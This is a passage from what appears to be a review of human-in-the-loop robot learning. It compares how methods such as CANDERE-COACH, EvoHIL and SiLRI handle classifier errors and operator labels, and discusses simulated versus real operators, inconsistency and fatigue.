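CANDERE-COACH's classifier can reinforce its own mistakes because it retrains on labels it has flipped. EvoHIL prevents this and also tests each update before using it, whereas CANDERE-COACH's published training loop updates the classifier after every minibatch without a check.

EvoHIL can do this because it assumes every confirmation is valid. It guards against the classifier's mistakes and the operator's omissions, but if she confirms a failure by accident, the classifier learns from that error. A feedback-correction classifier has to allow for errors in both kinds of label. In SiLRI, the operator instead uses a foot pedal to correct the success classifier's false positives and false negatives, which gives cleaner labels but demands more of her attention.

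Some of EvoHIL's rules would transfer easily to CANDERE-COACH. It could hold back part of its clean set and reject any update that does worse on it, although a test on 20 or 30 states would be noisy. A ban on learning from flipped labels would be riskier, because relabelling made the method work in Lunar Lander. One compromise would be to use flipped labels to train the policy but not the classifier.

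### What changes with real operators?

A scripted trainer that compares each action with an expert's reacts before the robot has a chance to recover, which can affect which algorithm looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms using several kinds of simulated person. The simulation that took over when progress stalled produced the same ranking as real users, while the one that reacted to single bad actions agreed with them less well. They had tuned the better simulation on human data, so it still needs to be tested with new people and tasks.

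Real operators are also inconsistent in different ways from a faulty sensor. In REPaIR's robot trial, the camera tended to fail in the same positions, whereas the operators who watched the failure videos contradicted their own judgments of identical scenes.

The trials provide much less evidence about differences between people. The GAINS and EvoHIL papers don't report how many operators supervised the robot training, and the BEE paper lists multiple operators as future work. The SiLRI team used one person for every method on a task, which makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but that person may get better at the task between methods. The team also wrote rules for when to take over, such as leaving the robot alone after its first serious deviation. Operators couldn't follow the rules strictly, but the rules probably made their timing more regular than an untrained user's would be.

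In the GAINS paper, Zhang and colleagues name tiredness as a cause of inconsistent takeovers, but none of these studies measured it. Training sessions in the SiLRI experiments lasted 40 to 65 minutes, long enough for attention to slip. Takeovers become rarer as the robot improves, so a falling count doesn't show whether the operator is tired. Showing operators the same failure videos before and after a session would be a better test, because the robot couldn't cause any change in the operators' timing.
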